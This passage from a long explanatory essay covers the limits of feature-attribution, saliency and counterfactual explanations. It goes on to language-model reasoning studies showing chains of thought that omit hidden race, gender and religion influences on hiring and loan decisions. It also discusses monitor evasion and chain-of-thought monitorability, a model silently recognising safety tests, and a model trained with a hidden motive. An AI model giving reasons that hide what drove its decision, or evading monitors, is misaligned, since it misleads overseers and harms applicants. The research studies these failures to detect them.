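The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. It is always ½ when the model has only two features.

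Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that assign a number to each feature and add them up, only Shapley values have three properties: the numbers sum to the output, absent features get zero, and a feature's number never falls when its contribution grows. Calculating them exactly takes a lot of computation, because 20 features already form more than a million sets, so programs usually sample the sets or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model.

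The properties do not guarantee a useful answer. In the file with two missing documents, measured against a complete file, each document adds 1 if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second. These average out, so both documents get a credit of 0, as they did from the flat line.

### Postcode, nationality and the missing input

The formula does not specify how to calculate v(S). A scoring model usually cannot run with a blank field, so somebody has to decide how to fill in the features treated as unknown. Conditional Shapley values draw the missing values from people who share the known features. Interventional Shapley values draw them from everybody, even if the resulting combination makes no sense.

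Suppose a model uses postcode and nothing else. It gives an average risk of 0.10 when the postcode is unknown and 0.60 for one particular postcode. In the data, everyone of a certain nationality lives there and nobody else does. An applicant from that postcode gets two different explanations:

| | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with nothing known | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Risk with postcode known | 0.60 | 0.60 |
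| Risk with nationality known | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Risk with both known | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Credit to postcode | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Credit to nationality | 0.25 | 0 |

Both columns are correct Shapley values for the same applicant and model. They differ because knowing her nationality reveals her postcode in the conditional calculation, while the interventional calculation treats the two as independent.

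Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values. Since those are hard to compute, they approximated them by assuming that features are independent, which in effect gives interventional values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used an example with the same structure as the table to argue that SHAP should be defined with interventional values instead. They reasoned that if a model ignores an input, changing that input cannot change the output, so it should get no credit.

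The values in the other column are also useful. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that crediting an unused feature can help reveal a proxy, as in redlining, the practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. A nationality credit of 0.25 would alert an auditor that the model sorts people by nationality even though it has no field for it. But a model that used nationality and ignored postcode would get the same two credits, so the auditor would not know which field to remove. Interventional values distinguish the two models, but computing them requires running the model on people who do not exist, such as residents of that postcode with a different nationality, and nobody has checked its outputs for such people.

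Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested interventional and conditional feature rankings for different purposes. For a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average and measured how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with interventional rankings, because the top features in conditional rankings sometimes included ones that the model did not use. In a second experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking found more of the 40, since a gene that the model does not use may still affect the body's response to the drug.

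An applicant who wants to change a lender's decision therefore needs the interventional column. A regulator has to be more careful with it, because a value of 0 for nationality can be correct about the formula even if the rule separates people perfectly by nationality.

### Heat maps on images

For an image input, a heat map colours the pixels that get the most credit. One common method computes slopes, as training does, but with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. A pixel is bright on the map if changing it slightly would strongly change the score for, say, a tumour.

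In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, which destroys the learning, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods Adebayo's team tested fully passed. For most methods, the map for a handwritten zero looked much the same whether the network had learned from real labels or random ones. A map that merely traces the edges in a picture can still look convincing, because people expect the network to use the outline of an organ or an animal.

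*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the randomisation test depend on the task. Guided backpropagation, which *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists among the methods that fail, passed on pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Developers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applied it to a new kind of image classifier and found that randomising the weights changed the maps greatly. Passing shows that a map depends on the weights, as a faithful map must, but the map can still mark the wrong pixels.

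### The nearest file with a different outcome

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision, without assigning credit to the inputs. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that she would have got the loan with £45,000. They write that this information can help a person understand the decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. The EU's highest court has since hinted that such explanations might meet a legal duty to explain.

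To compute one, a program searches for an altered file that gets the desired score and is as close as possible to the real one. "Close" needs a definition, and Wachter and colleagues suggest

d = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where xₖ and x′ₖ are the real and altered values of feature k. MADₖ measures how much that feature typically varies between people (it is the median distance from the median), so a given change counts as small if people differ a lot on that feature anyway. Adding up absolute differences also tends to concentrate the change in one or two features, which makes the result easier to read.

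In their experiment, the explanation depended heavily on how they defined distance. A small network predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance-test score. It gave a below-average prediction for one student, who had a grade average of 2.7 and a test score of 18.3. With a plain squared distance, the nearest file with an average prediction had a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at about 4. With the formula above, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the test score rose to 34.9.

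For two Black students in the same data, the program changed both the test score and the student's race, to white. The change of race is useless as advice, but it is direct evidence that the prediction depended on race, and it gives the student grounds to contest the prediction. However, a decision usually has several counterfactuals, and a lender that discloses only one could choose one that leaves race unchanged. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several, though mainly because different people can act on different ones.

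They also let each feature vary on its own, without modelling how one affects another. An applicant may be able to reach £45,000 only by changing jobs, and the model may then lower her score because she has just started a new one. This hardly matters for finding errors in a file. If the lender recorded £30,000 and she in fact earns £45,000, the counterfactual shows her that the mistake led to the refusal.

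### Small changes and rival methods

A small change in the input can change attributions abruptly. Network A from the earlier example, relu(x₁ + x₂) − 2 · relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1), outputs 0.99 for two half-legible documents with values of 0.50 and 0.49, and also for values of 0.50 and 0.51. In the first file, the slope for each document is +1, so a slightly less legible document would raise the output. In the second file, both slopes are −1. An explanation based on slopes would therefore give opposite accounts of two claimants with practically identical files and scores, even though both accounts would accurately describe the network.

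People can exploit this in large models. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey work in which manipulated inputs produce arbitrary attribution maps while the prediction hardly changes. LIME is also unstable because it draws its altered copies at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Drawing more copies reduces the problem, but an office that runs LIME only once will not see how much the explanation would vary.

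Different explanation methods also disagree about the same output. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared how six methods ranked the features on four tasks. The median correlation between rankings was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 means unrelated orders and −1 means reversed orders.

Disagreement alone does not show which method is wrong, so Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, built artificial tasks in which the true contribution of each feature was known. Each task had 20 features, of which only five or six mattered. When the true rule was a weighted sum, the correlation with the true ranking was 0.70 for LIME and 0.64 for SHAP. When the rule involved products of features, the correlations fell to 0.23 and 0.47, and LIME assigned 63% of its total importance to irrelevant features. Katakam's own method ranked the features more accurately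 than either in both cases.

These figures probably make the methods look worse than they are. The benchmark compares attributions with the rule that generated the data, not with what the trained network learned. The networks fitted their training examples perfectly, including the deliberate errors, so they may have used some features that are irrelevant to the rule. On two real datasets, Katakam averaged the attributions over many people, replaced the top features with their average values and retrained the model. The top features found by each of the five methods were about equally important. The choice of method matters less to an analyst who wants to know what a model generally relies on than to an official who has to explain one claimant's score.

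Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist so that anyone who reports an attribution also states the choices behind it, such as how the method treats a missing feature.

### Equally accurate models

Even a perfectly faithful attribution describes only one model, and an office could often have bought another that was just as accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

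*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how much explanations differ between models that make the same prediction. The study used 24 datasets from fields such as medicine, credit and criminal justice, and trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression three times on each. It then took the cases on which all five models agreed, ranked the features by SHAP value for each model, and compared the rankings in pairs. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and a logistic regression.

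One dataset came from COMPAS, a system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. For defendants whom both models rated high-risk, one model relied most on prior convictions and the other on age. In census data about income, the study looked at 200 people for whom the two models made the same prediction. The tree-based model consistently relied most on marital status, relationship and occupation, and the logistic regression on education, sex and age. A fairness auditor would see sex among the top three factors for only one of the models.

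Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to the kind of model. A logistic regression adds up separate effects, while a tree can let the effect of education depend on experience, so the two have to divide the credit differently. In a controlled test, models built with XGBoost, a tree-based method, agreed perfectly when only the random seed differed. This is weaker support than it sounds, because with XGBoost's usual settings changing the seed produces an identical model. Neural networks, where the starting weights do matter, disagreed with one another in 34.4% of comparisons.

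"Equally accurate" is also a loose description. The logistic regressions were right in 79% of cases on average and the tree-based models in about 82%. Two models counted as agreeing if both predicted yes, even if one estimated the risk at 51% and the other at 95%. The study also used different programs to compute SHAP values for the two kinds of model, which may account for part of the gap. With LIME on five datasets, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. Much of the disagreement remained, though, with an average correlation of only 0.66 between tree-based models and 0.58 across the two kinds.

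Both attributions can be true, since one model relied on convictions and the other on age. But if a defendant is told that his age was the main factor, that explanation depends on the court's choice of software as well as on him. Thackshanaramana suggests comparing several models before reporting a reason. When four models' rankings had an average correlation above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89% of the time. When the correlation was below 0.5, it agreed only 34% of the time. An office that has bought a single finished model cannot make this comparison.

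### Reading an attribution as advice

An attribution of 0.50 to income does not show that earning more would lower a person's risk estimate, though people may conclude that it would. Suppose a model uses income alone, gives an average risk of 0.10, and puts an applicant with £30,000 at 0.60. Any method whose credits add up to the difference between those two risks must give income 0.50. This is true whether the model's risk estimate falls steadily as income rises or climbs until £35,000 and only then falls. Earning £1,000 more would lower the applicant's estimate in the first case and raise it in the second, but the explanation would be the same in both.

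Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). For sufficiently flexible models and a broad family of methods that includes SHAP, someone who sees only the attribution may do no better than random guessing at whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) found that attribution can also fail for very simple functions if a single group of features is correlated, and proposes crediting whole groups. For the applicant in the table, a joint credit of 0.50 to postcode and nationality would avoid choosing between the columns, but it would not show which of the two features the model uses. A counterfactual answers the question about the £1,000 directly, because it comes from running the model on the changed file.

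A counterfactual explanation still gives no information about causes outside the model. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict diabetes, and one explanation gave the insulin level at which a woman's risk score would have been 0.51. A patient could easily mistake this level for a treatment target, but the network learned only which measurements go together with diabetes, and lowering one of them might not affect the disease. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's true characteristics from the values entered into the program. Changing an entered value causes the output to change, but it would take a medical trial or an economic study to find out whether changing the characteristic itself would change the person's health or their ability to repay a loan.

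### Models that pass inspection

The limits so far can arise without dishonesty, but Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that someone can also design a biased model to deceive these methods. The methods are vulnerable because they test the model on artificial cases, most of which are combinations of details that no real applicant would have. A supplier could build a model that decides real applications by nationality but recognises such combinations and judges them by income. The explainer would then report that income drives the decisions.

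Researchers have since worked on defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025), but Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that the problem is broader. In their view, post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model judges different groups by the same criteria, because that depends on causal facts that the model's inputs and outputs alone do not reveal.

Their argument still allows auditors to use attributions to detect a problem, though not to certify a model. If an interventional attribution gives nationality a large credit on realistic files, the supplier must answer for it. A credit of zero does not clear the model, because the supplier may have used a proxy for nationality or arranged the result. An explanation that the supplier itself computes and selects is even weaker evidence.

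### What imperfect explanations are good for

After a decade of such findings, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) argue for keeping these methods in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*. They accept that the explanations only approximate what a model does, but reject the inference, which they find in several critics, that the explanations are therefore useless. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who favours models that people can read from the start, argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, so nobody would need the original model. Boris Babic and colleagues call the understanding that doctors get from such explanations "fool's gold".

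Hatherley and colleagues reply that science is full of useful falsehoods, such as idealised models and thought experiments, which help people understand things they do not describe exactly. Human experts also often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and their colleagues rely on those reasons anyway. They argue that a doctor needs functional understanding, which is the ability to anticipate how the output would change if the patient's data were different. They cite one experiment in which explanations improved people's ability to do this, and another in which radiologists working with an AI system found lung lesions more accurately when they had heat maps.

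They also answer the objection that an explanation cannot justify a diagnosis. A doctor, they argue, can combine the heat map with what the hospital knows about the system, such as its error rate, the patients whose data trained it, and the cases in which it is known to fail. To keep explanations from making people too trusting, they propose remedies such as showing several explanations or requiring doctors to record their own judgement first. They do not claim that any of this solves the problem of opacity, which they regard as a collection of separate problems that each need their own tools.

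This defence succeeds against the general charge that such explanations are useless. Rudin's argument applies to an explanation of the whole model. A straight line can match a model exactly for cases close to one patient's and be wrong everywhere else, so it can explain her result faithfully without replacing the model. LIME found over 90% of the words that simple classifiers used, so a match between explanation and model is not a matter of luck, contrary to what some critics suggest.

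The defence of explanations computed after the decision is strongest where somebody can check the explanation against other evidence. A developer who sees that a wolf classifier responds to snow can test it on pictures of wolves in grass. A radiologist whose heat map highlights a metal marker instead of the lung can look at the scan again, and a claimant can compare a counterfactual explanation with her payslips. In each case, the user loses some time if the explanation is wrong, but may discover an error that nobody was looking for if it is right.

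The defence is much weaker when people must rely on the explanation without further checks. A claimant who wants *the* reason for a stopped payment usually cannot test the answer, and another method or another equally accurate model might have given her a different one. The comparison with human experts does not help much, because an appeal panel can question an official about her reasons and ask what she would have done in a slightly different case. Hatherley and colleagues themselves note a problem with justifications that differ from the real reasons. If a manager rejects a proposal for lack of money but is really afraid for his own position, finding the money will not change his mind. Similarly, supplying the payslip named in an unfaithful explanation will not restore a claimant's payment.

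### Faithful explanations of wrong decisions

Even if these difficulties disappeared and the lender could prove that income contributed 0.30 to the applicant's risk and postcode 0.20, the applicant would have an explanation of the 0.60 but no justification for the refusal. A more precise attribution would not establish whether 60 in 100 applicants like her default, or whether a lender should count postcode at all.

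An attribution looks the same whether the output is right or wrong. Katakam's networks misclassified between 8% and 16% of the test cases, yet their average confidence on those cases was about 94%. Every attribution method explained the wrong answers just as it would have explained right ones. If the caseworker's claimant is honest and the 87 is a mistake, a faithful explanation will still list the rent, the recent move and the missing payslip, each with its contribution.

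## The reasons language models give for their own decisions

Language models can state reasons for their decisions in words, which seems to avoid these problems. Asked to decide on a loan application, a model will write several paragraphs about income, debts and credit history before it approves or rejects the loan. The lender doesn't have to run thousands of altered copies of the application or choose between two kinds of Shapley value. The text also reads like a justification, with considerations weighed and a conclusion drawn from them.

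Researchers call the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer a chain of thought. Some models write one only when a user asks, but developers train reasoning models to do it routinely. This text may sound right without being faithful to how the model reached its answer.

### How a model can write reasons that leave out the cause

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, it converts all the text so far into long lists of numbers called activations, passes them through its layers, and computes a probability for every possible token. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The chain of thought can therefore affect the answer. If the model writes that an applicant's debts are too high, that sentence becomes part of the input it uses to produce the word "reject".

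But the application, including the applicant's name, is also part of the input. The name can influence the final word directly, without appearing in the reasoning. It can also influence the reasoning itself, by making the model more likely to write "the debts are too high" than "the debts are manageable". In that case the reasoning does lead to the decision, and deleting it might change the outcome, but a reader still cannot see why the model described the debts that way.

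Training does little to prevent language models from giving false or incomplete reasons for their decisions. A model first learns to predict text that people wrote, which includes many justifications that were not the writer's real reasons. Developers then usually reward it for answers that people rate highly or that a program can check. A reward for a correct answer does not depend on whether the model's reasoning mentioned everything that influenced the answer, and someone who rates an explanation by reading it cannot tell what it leaves out.

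Turpin and colleagues were the first to show, in 2023, that a chain of thought can rationalise a biased answer without revealing what caused it. Researchers have since applied the same idea to hiring and lending. They change one detail in a file, see whether the decision changes, and check whether the written reasons mention that detail.

### Résumés with a different name

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models to decide which candidates to interview. They took real information technology résumés and changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. In a simple version of the task, this seemed to work, and the groups' interview rates were almost equal.

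The gaps appeared when Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The racial gap in one model, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 percentage points to 11. Across all the models and settings, the average gaps reached 12 points. They consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description of its culture caused the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same size when they removed it.

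When three commercial models answered only yes or no, the description of Meta produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, but returned when they were also instructed to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Karvonen and Marks then searched the reasoning for mentions of race or gender, both by keyword and by having GPT-4o read it, and found none. They also tested Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason before answering, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the name reversed the decision for 63 résumés. In each case, a recruiter would have seen an ordinary assessment of the candidate's skills that did not acknowledge race or gender.

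The prompts may partly explain why the models did not mention race. An instruction to ignore race could make a model less likely to mention it without reducing its effect on the model's decisions. But employers who use language models are likely to give such instructions, so the result still applies to them.

Removing names would not solve the problem, and the gaps do not always run in the same direction. In another test, anonymous résumés listed membership of an alumni network, and the models favoured candidates from two historically Black colleges over those from Georgetown and Emory. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 100 résumés written for jobs in Singapore, each in 40 versions without names that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models tended to favour versions associated with Chinese and Caucasian men,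 while those associated with Malay and Indian women mostly ranked near the bottom.

Some of the details may have been relevant to the job, since belonging to a robotics club can suggest technical interest. But when the versions differed only in the stated language, which none of the jobs required, all four models that Tan and colleagues checked still most often chose the version associated with Chinese candidates.

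They also ran every test with and without a request for a short explanation before the verdict. On average, the gap between the most and least favoured groups grew slightly with explanations, from 6.5 to 7.2 points when models compared two résumés and from 6.3 to 7.2 points when they scored each one separately. The gap narrowed for some models and widened for others, and no statistical test showed a consistent effect. Employers therefore cannot rely on asking for reasons to make decisions fairer, but the evidence that it makes them less fair is weak.

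### Looking for influences nobody has thought of

These studies could find only the influences that the researchers had thought to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They look for "unverbalised biases", attributes of the input that systematically shift a model's decisions but do not appear as justifications in its reasoning. They use "bias" descriptively, in a sense close to the statistical one, and leave whoever runs the test to judge whether an influence is unfair.

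To test an attribute, the procedure makes two versions of each file, one that has the attribute or emphasises it and one that lacks it or plays it down. The model then accepts or rejects each version. Let b be the number of files that it accepts only with the attribute, and c the number that it accepts only without it. The attribute is an unverbalised bias if two conditions hold:

- b and c differ by more than chance would explain.
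- The reasoning for at least one version cites the attribute as a justification in no more than 30% of those b + c files.

Under the second condition, repeating a fact from the application does not count as citing it, but writing that it is "not a factor" does. Files that got the same decision twice are left out, because they provide no evidence that the attribute made a difference. The 30% threshold allows for mistakes in detecting mentions. Its exact value matters little, since most attributes came up in either very few or very many explanations.

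For the first condition, Arcuschin and colleagues use McNemar's test, which statisticians have used for paired yes-or-no results since 1947. Its usual form is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the attribute has no influence, a changed decision is as likely to go one way as the other. When the decisions on 60 files change, a 30-to-30 split gives a test statistic of 0. A 45-to-15 split gives 30²/60 = 15, which chance alone would produce about once in 9,000 tests. Since the procedure tests dozens of attributes, some would look significant by luck, so it divides the usual 5% limit by the number of attributes. With 100 attributes, the limit is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, and the 45-to-15 split is still significant.

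Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same file can get a different decision on a second run. A single changed decision is therefore weak evidence, and the test has to check whether many more decisions change in one direction than in the other.

Language models also carry out most of the search. One model reads 30 files from each task and suggests attributes that might matter, a second writes the altered versions, and a third checks whether the reasoning mentions the attribute. Another check removed 42% of the suggested attributes, usually because the two versions differed in something besides the intended attribute. Arcuschin and colleagues applied the procedure to seven models from 2025, made by Google, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Qwen. The three tasks were choosing candidates to interview (1,336 résumés), approving loans (2,500 applications)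 and admitting students (1,500 applications). The loan and student files were synthetic, though based on public data.

### One sentence about religion

Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Its reasoning for the rejection treated the ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable problem, while its reasoning for the approval treated the same ratio as a concern that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed. Neither text cited religion as a factor.

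Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when they belonged to a minority religion, or about 92 additional approvals. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

The published effect and test result imply that about 350 decisions changed, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. This imbalance is strong evidence that religion decided some cases, though nobody could tell which ones from the explanations alone. Some of the decisions would have changed on a second run of the same file, so the pair with the two framings of the debt ratio does not prove that religion decided that applicant's case.

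Another pair of applications concerned a 55-year-old janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude's reasoning called the income "exceptionally high for a janitor" and raised the possibility of fraud, and the model rejected the loan. When it described him as African American, the reasoning treated the same income as strong and as a sign that he could repay, and the model approved the loan. Each remark is defensible on its own, because the income is both high and unusual for a janitor. An explanation can therefore contain only reasonable statements and still omit what tipped the decision.

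Arcuschin and colleagues give one example from each of several groups of attributes:

| Model and task | Version it accepted more often | Gap in points | Changed decisions whose reasoning cited the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority religion | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | Female applicant | 4.3 | 10.9% |
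| QwQ-32B, hiring | Spanish language skills | 4.0 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B, loans | Formal writing | 4.4 | 2.4% |

Every gender effect that Arcuschin and colleagues report favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured the group associated with a minority. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured candidates with Black-sounding names or similar cues. Across all tasks, the gaps ranged from 1.5 to 6 points and averaged 3.4. The researchers also found effects they had not planned to look for, such as a preference for formal writing, which an auditor working from a standard list of protected groups would probably have missed.

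A test with planted influences suggests that the procedure is fairly reliable. Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour or penalise certain attributes, and either to hide this from its reasoning or to state it. The procedure found 34 of the 40 hidden influences and correctly flagged none of the 40 stated ones. The individual findings are less certain, because about a third of the reported gaps have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. However, these intervals are calculated as if the two versions of a file were unrelated, which leaves out part of the evidence that McNemar's test uses. Altered names may also carry other associations, such as with occupations, and the hiring task covered only software jobs.

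### Influences that the models did mention

Many influences did appear in the models' reasoning. For example, candidates' location and international experience affected hiring decisions, and the models discussed both openly. Arcuschin and colleagues state that in 83% of the table entries where a model showed no unverbalised bias, the reason was that the model had mentioned the attribute in its reasoning. The tables show a lower share: 40 of 131 such entries are marked as mentioned, and the rest as not significant or not tested. Even by the lower figure, models commonly cited attributes that affected their decisions.

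Models also differed widely in how often they mentioned an attribute. GPT-4.1 mentioned one attribute related to race in 6% of its ordinary responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5%. In the admissions task, the procedure dropped 87% of the attributes suggested for Grok because Grok's reasoning already cited them, and it found no unverbalised bias in that model.

But a model's reasoning can mention an attribute without giving it as a reason for the decision. Grok's reasoning on loans sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. The procedure counts this as a mention, so it could drop an attribute that was called irrelevant but did affect the decision. An applicant who was wrongly told that her background was irrelevant would be worse informed than one who read nothing about it.

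Training a model to reason at length did not obviously help. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and a related model without that training had the same number of unverbalised biases on the loan task, though some of the biases differed. For each model, the procedure dropped about 97% of suggested attributes because the model's reasoning cited them, so the two were about equally open in this respect.

### Tasks that need written steps

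Reading a model's reasoning is more useful when the model could not do the task without writing it down. Suppose a benefits office asks a model to work out a claimant's average monthly income from forty payslips, some weekly and some monthly. If the model cannot do the whole calculation internally, it has to write down intermediate totals and use them in later steps. A caseworker can check those totals, and if one is wrong, she has probably found the cause of a wrong answer.

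Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025) describe this as the difference between reasoning as computation and reasoning as rationalisation. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, they argue that models find it hard to hide what they are doing if they need to write out their reasoning to do it. Karvonen and Marks draw the same distinction to explain their results. A model can accept or reject a résumé without writing anything first, as it did in the yes-or-no tests, so it can easily produce a plausible rationale that leaves out part of the cause.

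This is why Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, still recommend monitoring chains of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They accept that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and warn that the way developers build later models could remove this source of information. Their proposal is compatible with the hiring results, because a model may need to write down a plan for a long series of forbidden actions but can slightly favour one group of applicants without a plan.

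Arcuschin and colleagues point out that even reasoning a model needs to write down can be incomplete. In the payslip example, the model may have to write down every total to find the income, but then need no further steps to treat that income as reassuring or suspicious. Its written reasoning would faithfully show how it calculated the income, but might not show why it judged the income as it did.

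Newer models also seem to need written reasoning less. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, fewer tasks will require a model to write out its reasoning.

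These measurements are more recent than the hiring and loan studies, but they cover how much a model can do without writing, or how well an overseer can follow it. They do not show how often a current model's explanation of a loan decision is faithful. The hiring and loan studies found gaps in models that their developers have since replaced, and the gaps in today's models could be larger or smaller. *Technical primer* (2026), published in December by the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness is poorly understood.

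### Changing the activations

If the written reasons are incomplete, researchers can also look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender in several models whose weights are public. For race, they gave each model similar texts about Black and white people, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, a particular combination of activations that tends to be higher for one group.

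They then removed the information by moving every activation to a neutral point along that direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − m)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction scaled to length 1, v·u is how far v lies along u, and m is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If one group averages 2 and the other 6, the midpoint is 4. An activation at 5.5 moves to 4 and otherwise stays the same.

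With this change, the gaps in interview rates usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. The change also reduced the gaps that came from college affiliations, although Karvonen and Marks had found the direction with entirely different texts. This is good evidence that information about race inside the models affected their decisions. But they made the change in open models and read the reasoning of commercial ones, so the result does not directly show what happened in the 63 résumés. The change also reduced performance on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

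### Translating activations into text

This method works only for an influence that somebody already suspects. In May, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a newer method that describes in ordinary language whatever an activation contains. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

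The method uses two modified copies of the language model. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The researchers compare the result with the original and train both copies to reduce the error:

L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

In this formula, h is the original activation, V(h) is the verbaliser's description of it, and R is the reconstructor. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstructor has to fill in the missing information, and the error tends to rise. Nobody has to know in advance what the activation means, which matters because no one has correct descriptions to compare against.

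This formula does not require the descriptions to make sense to people, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train the verbaliser on ordinary summaries of text, and later in training they use a penalty that helps keep the wording readable. They measure success on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions leave out a good deal of what is in an activation.

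One test used a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the description mentioned a rabbit, which suggested the model had planned its rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The line then often ended in "mouse" or "house". The change worked only about half the time, but it shows that the description had captured something that affected the output.

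The method has also found things that models do not write about. In a safety test that gave Claude the chance to delete important files, Anthropic found signs in 16% of cases that the model recognised it was being tested, although it never wrote this. The figure was 26% on a popular set of programming problems and less than 1% in ordinary conversations. Nobody can directly check what a model has recognised, but if the descriptions are broadly right, the rate should be higher in tests than in ordinary use, as it was here.

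More relevant to a lender, the descriptions can include a person's gender or occupation when the model has inferred it from the context. Such a description could show that a model had inferred an applicant's gender even though its reasoning did not mention it. It would not show that gender affected the decision, because a model can represent a fact without using it. To find that out, someone would still have to change the activation or compare the model's decisions on two versions of the file.

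The descriptions can also be false. One for the couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Mistakes about the text are easy to catch, but a false claim about why a model did something could look as convincing as a true one. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across many descriptions and check them with other methods. In another test, they trained a model to have a hidden motive and asked an automated auditor to find it. The auditor succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts with the method and in less than 3% without it.

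The Jacobian lens is another method for reading activations. It averages slopes inside the model over many positions in a text to produce one fixed formula for each layer, which turns activations into a list of concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version in *Circuits Updates*. It gives less weight to positions that add noise and picks up intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably.

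### What developers expect from these methods

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside language models, spent years trying to explain them fully. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had turned to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. It has proved difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but feasible to translate its activations into text. Anthropic has used this translation method to audit new models before release, though such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

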